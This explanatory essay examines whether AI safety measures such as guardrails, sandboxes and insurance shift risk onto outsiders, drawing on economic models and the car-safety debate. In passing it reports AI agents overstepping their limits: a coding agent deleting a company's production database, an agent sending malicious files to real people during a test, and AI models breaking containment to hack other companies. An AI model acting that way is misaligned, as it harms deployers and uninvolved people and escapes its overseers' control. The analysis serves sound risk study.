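# Can safety measures that protect AI deployers shift risk onto everyone else?

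## How protecting one party can cost another

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence can protect themselves against its failures with technical measures, such as filters and isolated computing environments, and financial ones, such as insurance. Each can lower the losses of the company that adopts it, but the effect on everyone else is harder to predict. A company that expects smaller losses may use AI more widely or less carefully, and people who had no say in the arrangement may then suffer more harm than before. Economists and injury researchers have debated this possibility for decades in connection with cars and insurance, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

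A *developer* is a company that trains an AI model. A *deployer* is a company or person who puts an AI system to use. A developer that offers its own model is also a deployer. An *outsider* is someone a deployment may harm who doesn't run it, buy it or have a contract about it.

### One agent and four protections

Suppose a company that sells background checks to employers runs an AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software on its own instead of only answering questions. The agent writes to courts and former employers, updates the company's files and sends out finished reports. It can hurt the company by wrecking those files. It can also hurt a job applicant, an outsider who never hired the company. If the agent confuses her with someone who has the same name, her report may show a stranger's criminal conviction and she may lose the job.

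In real incidents, AI agents have affected both deployers and outsiders. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The loss fell first on PocketOS, the deployer. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) covers an incident in which an agent's messages reached people outside the test.

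The background-check company could add a *guardrail* against all harmful actions. A guardrail is a technical check that blocks some of an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. If it catches a conviction matched to the wrong person as reliably as a command to delete files, both the company and the applicant lose less.

The deployer could instead build a *technical sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach or damage, around only its own data. The agent then works on a copy of the files, so a botched update is easy to undo. But the reports still go out with the same mistakes as before.

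Buying insurance does not immediately make accidents less likely. A policy that covers only the company's own losses does not help the applicant. Liability insurance, which pays damages the company owes to others, may help her collect, especially if the company is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the full damages it might cause. The agent's vendor may also give the company an *indemnity*, a promise to pay its legal losses. This shifts some of the cost of a successful lawsuit from the company to the vendor, but the applicant has still lost the job.

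All of this describes the position before anyone has reacted to the new protection.

### Three channels

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer, or made it seem so. Hedlund, who surveyed the theory in a lecture to injury researchers, described it as the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. In the standard example, a driver with better brakes can go faster and arrive sooner with no more danger to himself than before. A pedestrian on the road ahead benefits from the better brakes but is also exposed to the higher speed, so whether she ends up safer depends on how much faster he goes. The driver also has to notice the improvement. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* points out that better brakes encourage drivers to go faster, while a shatterproof windscreen does not.

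A stronger theory, *risk homeostasis*, holds that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and act to restore it whenever something lowers it. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes risk compensation, the claim that a protective act induces risky behaviour, from homeostasis, which is a claim about the psychology behind that behaviour. Drivers who respond to a safety measure by speeding up slightly are compensating, whether or not they have a preferred level of risk. Much of the dispute goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American car safety rules. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, rejects the study's results as erroneous.

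*Moral hazard* means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else will pay for the loss. A shopkeeper with fire insurance, for example, puts off repairing a bad chimney. The insurance pays for lost stock but, unlike the brakes, doesn't make a fire less likely or less severe. If a fire spreads next door, the neighbour suffers because the shopkeeper had less reason to make the repair.

*On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term "moral hazard" to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it for a mixture of bad character and temptation that they tried to detect and refused to insure. Baker also argues that standard economic accounts exaggerate how much real insurance weakens people's incentives to take care. Insurers can also counter this effect with deductibles, premiums priced to each policyholder's risk, monitoring, and refusal to pay when a policyholder breaks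 the terms (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. By definition, moral hazard pushes policyholders toward taking less care, but how much care they actually give up is an empirical question.

*Displacement* moves harm from a protected party to an unprotected one, even if the protected party's behaviour doesn't change. Floodwater moves this way when one bank of a river has a higher levee than the other. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a modelling study of the Sny Island levee district on the Mississippi, which compared floods with and without the levees. The levees prevent about $51 million a year in flood damage, mostly to farming, but put up to 8 feet of additional water on the town of Hannibal, Missouri. ProPublica's *New Model Shows Towns on the Wrong Side of an Illinois Levee* describes tests based on a repeat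 of the great flood of 1993. Higher levees would spare some land behind them more than 16 feet of water, but floodwaters on the Missouri side would be up to 1.7 feet higher than in 1993.

A levee can add to flood risk in more than one way. Nicholas Pinter, who led the levee study, told CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016) that the levees around Natomas, a neighbourhood of Sacramento, were ill-advised because their purpose was to encourage construction. Besides pushing water elsewhere, the levees there draw new houses onto a flood plain, where they would flood if the levees failed.

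### Care level and activity level

The background-check company can respond to a new protection without becoming careless in any ordinary sense. It can just sell more reports.

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident law, separates two decisions. The *care level* is how carefully someone does something each time, such as how fast a driver goes or how many checks a report goes through. The *activity level* is how much of it they do, such as how many miles they drive or how many reports they produce. If *x* is the spending on care per use, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm per accident and *z* the number of uses, then expected harm is *z* × *p(x)* × *h*. More care lowers *p* but doesn't stop *z* from rising.

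To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the company sells 10,000 reports a month, and damage to its own files costs it an average of $8 per report. One report in 1,000 lists a false conviction, which costs the applicant $2,000, or an average of $2 per report. The filter halves both losses, while the sandbox cuts the company's loss by 90% and leaves the applicants' loss unchanged.

| | Reports a month | Company's own losses | Applicants' losses | Total |
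|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Filter, same volume | 10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Filter, triple volume | 30,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Sandbox, same volume | 10,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Sandbox, triple volume | 30,000 | $24,000 | $60,000 | $84,000 |

The filter halves the harm from each report, but tripling the number of reports still raises total harm by 50%. If a measure cuts the harm per use by a fraction *r*, total harm rises once the number of uses grows by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). After a 50% cut, total harm rises if uses more than double, and after a 90% cut, it rises if they grow more than tenfold.

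Volume would grow because low-margin jobs that the company used to turn away become profitable. Before the sandbox, a report was worth selling only if it brought in at least $8 more than the other costs of producing it. With the sandbox, that minimum drops to 80 cents, leaving out the price of the sandbox itself. The company doesn't count the applicants' $2 per report in either case.

### Why some of the cost goes unpaid

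That $2 is an *external cost*, the expected harm to outsiders that the deployer does not pay for. It brings the total expected loss per report to $2.80 with the sandbox in place. The deployer will sell reports that bring in between 80 cents and $2.80 above other costs, even though they do more harm than good. Reports that bring in more than $2.80 above other costs are worth having on this accounting, even though they leave applicants as a group worse off.

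Whether lawsuits close the gap depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for every accident he causes. Under negligence, which Shavell (1980) calls the dominant form, he pays only if he took less care than the courts require. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell shows that the negligence rule leads people to drive too much. A driver who takes due care owes nothing to the pedestrians he still occasionally hits, so he considers only his own enjoyment when deciding whether to go out. Similarly, if careful taxi drivers never pay for injured pedestrians, competition sets fares that leave out the cost of the injuries, so passengers take more rides than they would at the full price and more pedestrians get hurt. Strict liability would add that cost to the fare. This result is theoretical and assumes that courts make no mistakes and injurers can pay.

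Customers are in a better position than pedestrians because they can stop buying. In Shavell's restaurant example, diners who know the risk of food poisoning consider it when deciding whether a meal is worth the price, so they avoid a dirty kitchen even if no court would make the restaurant pay. Employers who receive bad background checks can likewise switch to another company. The job applicant doesn't have that option because she buys nothing from the company.

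Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in discussing market failures in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to guide. They argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. The background-check agent could cause harms of all three kinds. Its needless enquiries might waste ten minutes for each of several thousand people, none of whom would sue over it. A false record of a conviction might sit in a file for two years before anyone lost a job because of it. And the applicant may hear only that the employer chose someone else. The report's own example is an AI system that enables people to create intimate images of someone without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product.

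Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Liability law might correct some of this, but Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how well existing law fits. Developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, and much of the information about how they manage risk is not public. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear legal answer to that question after AI models broke containment and hacked other companies.

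An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, complained of "privatized profits but socialized harms". The respondent added that everyone who works for one AI developer is exposed to the recklessness of all the others. If so, a developer's own staff are outsiders to its rivals' deployments. This is one expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it shows that who counts as an outsider depends on the deployment.

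### The outsider test

Evaluations of any protective measure should therefore check whether harm to outsiders changed, separately from harm to users or total harm. In the last row of the table, the sandbox reduces the company's own losses by 70% compared with no protection, but triples the applicants' losses. Total harm still falls by 16%, so anyone who looked only at the total would call the sandbox a success.

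Total road deaths can hide what happened to people outside the car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024 Pedestrians* (2026) reports that 42,708 people died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2006 and 42,721 in 2022. Over the same period, pedestrian deaths rose 58%, from 4,795 to 7,593, while all other deaths fell 7%. Population growth explains only a small part of the increase, since the pedestrian death rate rose from 1.6 to 2.3 per 100,000 people. Totals can also hide an improvement, as they did between 1975 and 2006, when total deaths fell just 4% while pedestrian deaths fell 36%. Pedestrian deaths have recently fallen again, and GHSA's *U.S. Pedestrian Deaths Fall for Third Straight Year* (2026) projects 6,732 for 2025, which is still 5% above 2019.

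For AI, even data on total harm are poor. Bengio and colleagues note that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current risk management works. Existing records probably overrepresent harms to deployers, because a company knows at once when its database is gone but may never learn that an applicant lost a job over someone else's conviction.

Counting harm to outsiders separately would still not show what caused it. The IIHS table shows that pedestrian deaths rose after 2009 but not why, and vehicle design, speed and street lighting all affect them. To attribute any part of such a rise to a safety measure, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened to the same outsiders without it, for instance by comparing places or vehicles that had the measure with similar ones that did not.

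## How much of a safety gain a deployer takes back

The earlier table assumed that the background-check company tripled its reports. Economists can instead derive the growth from what each extra unit earns a company and what it puts at risk. They use models to calculate what a self-interested deployer would do under stated assumptions, but these models don't measure what real companies do.

### A deployer and its outsiders

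Let *a* be the scale of a deployment, in units such as thousands of reports a month. Suppose it earns the deployer 10*a* − *a*²/2 before accident losses. The first unit earns almost 10, each later one earns a little less, and expanding beyond *a* = 10 lowers the total. Each unit also causes an expected loss of *d* to the deployer and *e* to outsiders.

A deployer that pays only for its own losses will expand until the next unit earns no more than *d*. At scale *a*, the next unit earns 10 − *a*, so the deployer stops at *a* = 10 − *d*. The outsiders' loss *e* does not affect the decision.

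With *d* = 4 and *e* = 2, the deployer chooses a scale of 6. It earns 42, loses 24 to accidents and keeps 18. Outsiders lose 12, so the deployment is worth 6 to everyone combined. Suppose a protection halves the loss the deployer bears per unit. The deployer expands to 8 whether the protection is a guardrail, a sandbox or an insurance policy, but the consequences of the three differ a great deal.

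| | Scale | Gain to deployer and insurer | Harm to outsiders | Net social benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Guardrail that halves *d* and *e* | 8 | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| Sandbox that halves only *d* | 8 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Insurance that pays half of *d* | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The guardrail makes each unit half as dangerous to everyone. If the deployer had kept to the old scale, outsiders' harm would have fallen from 12 to 6. Because the deployer expands, it falls only to 8, so changed behaviour takes back one third of the expected safety gain. This share is called the *offset*.

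The sandbox doesn't protect outsiders, and their harm rises to 16 because the deployer does more of the activity. Net social benefit still rises from 6 to 16, since the deployer gains 14 and outsiders lose 4. The deployer could compensate them in full and still gain 10, but nothing in the example requires it to. If it had to pay for their losses as well as its own, it would keep the activity at a scale of 6 even with the sandbox, and net social benefit would be 18.

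Insurance changes the deployer's behaviour in the same way without preventing any losses. The policy pays half of *d* for a premium that doesn't depend on *a*, so the deployer bears a loss of 2 per unit instead of 4. The extra units, from 6 to 8, earn between 2 and 4 each, but each causes a loss of 4 shared by the deployer and insurer, and a loss of 2 to outsiders. Net social benefit therefore falls from 6 to 0.

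At a break-even premium of 16, the deployer keeps 16, compared with 18 without insurance. It would buy the policy only to avoid large, sudden losses, a benefit not counted in these figures. If the insurer charged 2 per unit instead of a fixed sum, the deployer would again face the full cost of 4 per unit. It would return to a scale of 6, and outsiders' harm would return to 12.

### When outsiders gain

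As in the background-check table, outsiders gain only if harm per unit falls by a larger factor than activity grows. Here activity grows from 6 to 8, a factor of 4/3, so *e* has to fall by more than 25%. If a filter halved the deployer's losses per unit but cut outsiders' losses per unit by only 20%, total harm to outsiders would rise from 12 to 1.6 × 8 = 12.8.

How much activity grows depends on how strongly the risk was holding the deployer back. Suppose *d* is 8 instead of 4, so the deployer starts at a scale of 2 and outsiders lose 4. The guardrail that halves both losses then leads the deployer to triple its scale to 6, and outsiders' harm rises to 6, whereas the same guardrail reduced their harm when the deployer started at a larger scale. With this benefit curve, the threshold is half the scale the deployer would choose if it lost nothing from accidents. Reducing both losses by the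 same small percentage raises harm to outsiders if the deployer starts below that threshold and lowers it if the deployer starts above.

All of this assumes that the deployer knows its own risk, maximises average profit and takes the same care with every unit. If it also dropped some of its checks after installing the guardrail, *e* would fall by less than half and outsiders would do worse than the table shows.

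### A laboratory that shares the catastrophe

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) examines a single AI laboratory whose own survival is at stake, which might seem to make it less likely to overreach. Its system either causes a catastrophe that kills everyone, including the laboratory's staff, or does no harm.

Let *C* be how capable the system is, or how widely the laboratory deploys it, and let *S* be the amount of safety work. People outside the laboratory do the safety work first, and then the laboratory chooses *C*. The probability of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), which equals 1 when *C* is zero, falls as *C* increases and improves with more safety work. The laboratory receives a payoff of *C* + *k* if everyone survives and 0 otherwise.

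The constant *k* is the value the laboratory places on surviving with *C* at zero. It is positive if the laboratory would rather go without advanced AI than die in a catastrophe. A commenter objected that some useful AI systems pose no catastrophic danger, so survival should be certain over a range of capability. Trammell replied that *C* = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is entirely safe. On that reading, *k* includes the value of everything people could get from safe AI.

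The laboratory's expected payoff is exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*), the probability of survival times the payoff from surviving. A small increase in *C* raises that payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the survival probability at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The laboratory raises *C* until the two rates are equal, which gives *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. When *S* is at least *k*, the survival probability is then exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

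In this example, *k* = 1. When *S* is 1, the laboratory builds nothing dangerous and survival is certain. Doubling *S* to 2 makes a system with *C* = 1 worth the risk, and the probability of survival falls to 0.61. Doubling *S* again leads the laboratory to choose *C* = 3, and the probability falls to 0.47. If the laboratory had stayed at *C* = 1, the second doubling would have raised it to 0.78.

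The laboratory serves its own interests by accepting a lower chance of survival in return for a larger prize, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89. An outsider who gets nothing from the extra capability is left with only the lower chance of survival. So a deployer can make outsiders worse off even when it runs exactly the same risk as they do, because it gets a benefit that they don't.

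The result depends heavily on *k*. If *k* is zero, the laboratory always expands until the chance of survival is 1/e, or about 0.37, so safety work makes no difference to survival. If *k* is negative, safety work raises that chance. With *k* = −1, it rises from 0.14 to 0.22 to 0.29 as *S* goes from 1 to 2 to 4. But a laboratory with a negative *k* considers life without advanced AI worse than death, and it takes more risk at every level of *S* than one with a positive *k*.

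### Safety as a discount on capability

Trammell explains these results by comparing the laboratory, which chooses between capability and survival, to a shopper choosing between carrots and potatoes. Safety work that doubles *S* lets the laboratory have twice as much capability at the same chance of survival, which is like halving the price of carrots. A shopper may respond to cheaper carrots by buying fewer potatoes, and a laboratory may respond to the safety work by accepting a lower chance of survival.

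When *k* is zero, the laboratory's payoff is zero if it lacks either capability or survival. It then uses the whole safety gain to get more capability and leaves survival where it was. When *k* is positive, the laboratory can manage without capability, which makes the two closer substitutes. Because each unit of capability now carries less risk, the laboratory gives up some survival to get more capability. With *k* = 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 doubles *C* + *k* from 2 to 4, so *C* triples from 1 to 3.

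The argument doesn't require an exponential curve. If the survival probability is 1 − (*C*/*S*)², for example, which stays nearly flat while capability is low, a laboratory with *k* = 0 chooses a survival probability of two thirds whatever the value of *S*. The argument does require safety work to help more at higher levels of capability. Work that made modest systems much safer but did little for ambitious ones would not make extra capability less risky, so the laboratory would have less reason to respond by building something more dangerous.

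The laboratory chooses *C* based on its estimate of *S*, which may be wrong. Again with *k* = 1, suppose *S* is 2 but the laboratory thinks it is 4. It chooses *C* = 3 instead of 1, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. If *S* instead rises from 2 to 4 and the laboratory doesn't notice, it keeps *C* at 1 and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78.

A laboratory that always thinks *S* is twice its true value takes far more risk at every level of *S* than one that judges it correctly, but its response to a safety gain can be proportionally the same. When *S* doubles from 2 to 4, the survival probability falls by 22% for both. In a reply to another comment, Trammell said that proportional disagreement about the size of the risk changes little, while disagreement about how much additional safety work achieves can change the outcome a lot. One reader suggested publicising the difference when a project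 reduces risk by much less than people think, since the project may otherwise do net harm, as greenwashing can.

### A ceiling on useful capability

The model so far assumes that the value of capability to the laboratory grows without limit. Air travel shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Trammell argues that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore made crashes more common by making flying worthwhile. Once planes were widely used, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight, because passengers gain little when a pilot flies as recklessly as possible.

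The same pattern appears in the laboratory model if capability above some level is useless. The table keeps *k* = 1 and compares unlimited capability with a ceiling of *C* = 3.

| Safety work *S* | *C*, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | *C*, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
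| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

If *S* increases from 2 to 8 and a laboratory keeps *C* at 1, survival rises from 0.61 to 0.88. If the laboratory can also raise *C*, survival rises only to 0.69 with the ceiling, so the laboratory takes back about 71% of the gain. Without the ceiling, it takes back more than the whole gain, and survival falls below 0.61. A hard ceiling is a simplification. The value of extra capability would more plausibly taper off, and then a little of each safety gain would always go into more capability.

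The two-party example also has a ceiling, at *a* = 10, beyond which more deployment no longer benefits the deployer. This is why the guardrail helped outsiders when the deployer started at 6 and hurt them when it started at 2. For AI, the size of the offset therefore depends partly on whether safety worries are already limiting how much laboratories deploy.

The laboratory in the model adjusts immediately, but a real one would need months or years to build the more dangerous system, and survival chances would be higher in the meantime. Trammell presents the model as a way to think through the logic and says that a model this simple is not a realistic picture of any domain.

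### Racing against rivals

A laboratory with competitors has another reason to trade safety for performance, because a slightly riskier system may win the market. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of this choice. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates it with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company and government, yet several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before. In the model, this can happen because the breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, and each company then gives up the extra safety to try to outperform its rivals.

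The exception is a company already at its *performance boundary*, where more performance would be prohibitively expensive. Such a company can't take more risk in pursuit of performance, so better safety always reduces danger. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, since careless companies are the ones likely to be at the boundary. If companies are somewhat careful, a small safety improvement may just encourage them to take more risk, and only a large one is sure to help.

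Modeling Cooperation thinks safety improvements are much less likely to make things worse overall than Trammell's formula might suggest. In the racing model, that outcome requires the improvement to work at all levels of performance and the contest for first place to follow a particular mathematical form. The announcement calls it highly unlikely in practice. In Trammell's model, the same outcome can occur with a single laboratory and no rival, but only if safety work helps more at higher levels of capability and the laboratory starts well below the level at which more capability stops being useful. Because conditions like these can fail, Trammell also expects the safety gain to be only partly offset in most cases.

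*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies two states racing to use a dangerous military technology. Each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by a smaller amount called *enmity*, and winning leaves the winner's payoff unchanged.

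In one numerical case, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster at each attempt. If the risk from the most powerful version is below about 17%, both states always use it. Somewhat above 17%, they can settle into using it only when they are level with each other, and at high enough risks they never use it. A technical advance that lowers the risk from just above 17% to just below can raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states start using the most powerful version in situations where they had held back. Further advances then lower the chance again, since the states have no riskier option left to move to.

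Bitter rivals reach that point sooner. They will already use the most powerful version at risks that would deter milder rivals, so a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the danger between them. They still start from a worse position, because greater enmity never makes a race safer in this model. The payoffs count only the two states, although arms races also endanger people in neutral countries, according to the paper.

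Other models of the same family vary what the competitors know and what they pay. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a large increase in the chance of winning. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance, and vary the price of computing power. They find that subsidizing computing power for the more careful competitor does not reliably make the race safer unless that competitor is much more careful than its rivals. These results come from solving equations for chosen parameter values, with no data on what laboratories spend.

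A racing laboratory has two motives to go too fast, because it wants to finish first and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these motives. In the model, three laboratories go through a *takeoff period*, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research.

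If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the contest for first place accounts for an average of 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25%, the contest accounts for 44%, and the danger that each laboratory leaves to the others accounts for more than half. The shares are averages because they depend on which motive Gan removes first.

In Gan's model, if the race continues, raising every laboratory's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common rule. Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan sets the amount of safety work in advance, so the model doesn't show whether better safety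 techniques would make laboratories go faster. The figures come from a scenario, and many of its inputs are judgments. The common rule is the best one only for the laboratories, since it leaves out losses to everyone else.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence on whether people behave as these models suppose. Pairs of participants competed in a stylised race where unsafe development was faster and paid more but carried a private risk. They often chose it even in the version where that risk could reach 90%. They were more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so, and participants who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. This last result fits Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a capable competitor who has fallen behind may cut corners. However, the participants were volunteers in a game,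 and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers, regulators and reputations to consider.

### Rules for one company in a chain

A deployer often builds on a model that another company trained, as the background-check company might. A safety requirement for one company can then change how much care the other takes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a *generalist* that creates a general-purpose AI model and a *specialist* that adapts it to a particular use. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue, the generalist invests in safety, and finally the specialist decides how much safety to add.

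In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, final safety is 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The generalist stops investing, because the specialist must now supply the whole 0.49 by itself or abandon the product. The specialist complies, since it can still make a profit of about 0.005. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

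A weaker requirement can reduce safety more. With the same equal division, a minimum of 0.4 would also lead the generalist to stop investing, and final safety would fall by a fifth. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, because it is at least as high as the safety level the companies would have reached anyway.

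Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, some weak safety requirement on the specialist alone will lower safety. In a larger example with one generalist and three specialists, setting a minimum safety level for the specialists lowered safety in two of the three uses. Adding a minimum for the generalist prevented this.

Rules that bind both companies can raise both their profits. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the total to 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. An informal promise would not be credible without the law, because once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the agreed 0.5. Requiring only the specialist to bring the total to 1 would also double safety, but the generalist would contribute less than a third of that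 safety and leave the specialist with no profit.

The model assumes that enforcement is certain and, in this version, that customers pay more for a safer product. Neither company's accounts include harm to people who aren't customers. A job applicant would benefit from the higher standard only if the safety that employers pay for, such as fewer mistaken records, also happened to protect her.

### Deploying more than people can check

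Deployers can also take back a safety gain by checking less. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI is lowering the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification depends on scarce human experts. They expect companies to respond by deploying agents whose output nobody has properly checked.

They write the resulting damage as (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*, where *L* is the amount of work that AI agents do, *s* is the share of that work that people can affordably verify, and *τ* measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. A company chooses how many agents to use and how much to spend on verification. It pays for the damage at a rate *ℓ*, which reflects lawsuits, insurance requirements and lost reputation. If *ℓ* is close to zero, as it may be when harms are diffuse, enforcement is weak or the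 company lacks the assets to pay a court judgment, the company spends the minimum on verification and outsiders bear the risk.

Better-behaved agents also reduce the company's incentive to check them. Whether outsiders end up safer depends on how quickly checking gets more expensive. Suppose that halving the unchecked share of the work always costs the same amount. If a new model halves the damage from each unchecked output, the company can skip one round of checks. The unchecked share then doubles and expected damage returns to its old level, so the company saves the cost of the checks and outsiders gain nothing. If *ℓ* halves while the model stays the same, the company skips the same round of checks, but expected damage doubles.

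In the two-party example, only the scale of deployment changed. Here the company's level of care changes too, and the two changes can compound each other. If an agent does half as much damage per unchecked mistake, but the company checks its work a little less and deploys it a lot more, so that the total amount of unchecked work doubles, outsiders are no better off.

Companies may also use one AI system to check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that two similar systems are likely to miss the same errors, so the share of work that appears verified can rise while the agents drift further from what people want. The company then expands because it believes it is safer than it is, as Trammell's laboratory does when it overestimates *S*.

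The argument depends on human checking remaining slow and expensive and on competition rewarding rapid deployment. Catalini and colleagues call their treatment of over-deployment a sketch and leave the full formal version for later. They also note that deployers might verify too little even under fairly good liability rules, because a company that develops better checking tools or discovers a new kind of failure helps every other deployer but pays the whole cost itself.

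## What car safety rules did to drivers and pedestrians

Models like these can produce almost any offset, depending on their inputs, but road traffic has left a long record that researchers can measure instead. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths outside cars should rise even while deaths inside them fall. Risk compensation would hurt pedestrians most, and counting their deaths is one of the better ways to detect it.

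### Peltzman's projection

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windscreen that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

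Peltzman expected risk compensation to reduce that gain. He thought drivers would respond to the added protection by driving faster, which would leave them more time to earn money, and that the extra crashes would injure pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Peltzman used published death figures, along with economic and other variables, to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. The estimate was about the same as the actual number of deaths. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he said he was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The rules seemed to have saved some car occupants while causing more pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a monograph from the same year, he described the evidence more cautiously as "broadly consistent" with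 some increase in risk-taking.

The conclusion depends on the projection of how many people would have died without the rules. If the engineers were right, the rules prevented about one death in six. A projection that was 17% too low would hide that entire saving and make it look as if it had been completely offset.

In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) argued that Peltzman's death rates combined cases that should have been separated, and that some of his variables were poor measures of what they were supposed to represent. Robertson changed the model to account for whether cars or motorcycles were involved and removed the variables he considered distorting. With the revised model, he found that regulation had reduced deaths. Occupant deaths had fallen substantially, and pedestrian deaths were unaffected. The correction for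 motorcycles matters because motorcyclists count as people outside cars, so if more people take up motorcycling, deaths outside cars rise even if car drivers behave just as before.

Other economists reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model altered his result a great deal, and estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering effects seemed to "swamp" it.

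Looking back decades later for Chicago Booth, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. But he stood by the theory and said his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases, not its existence.

### Seat-belt laws

With a national rule, researchers can only compare the whole country before and after, and many other things change over the same period. State seat-belt laws allow a better comparison because states adopted them at different times. New York's came first, in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one.

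Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. States that adopted belt laws early may have differed from the others in ways that also affected road deaths, so Cohen and Einav measured changes within each state and removed changes common to all states in a given year. This accounts for lasting differences between states, but the estimates would still be biased if states tended to pass belt laws just as their roads were becoming safer or more dangerous for some other reason.

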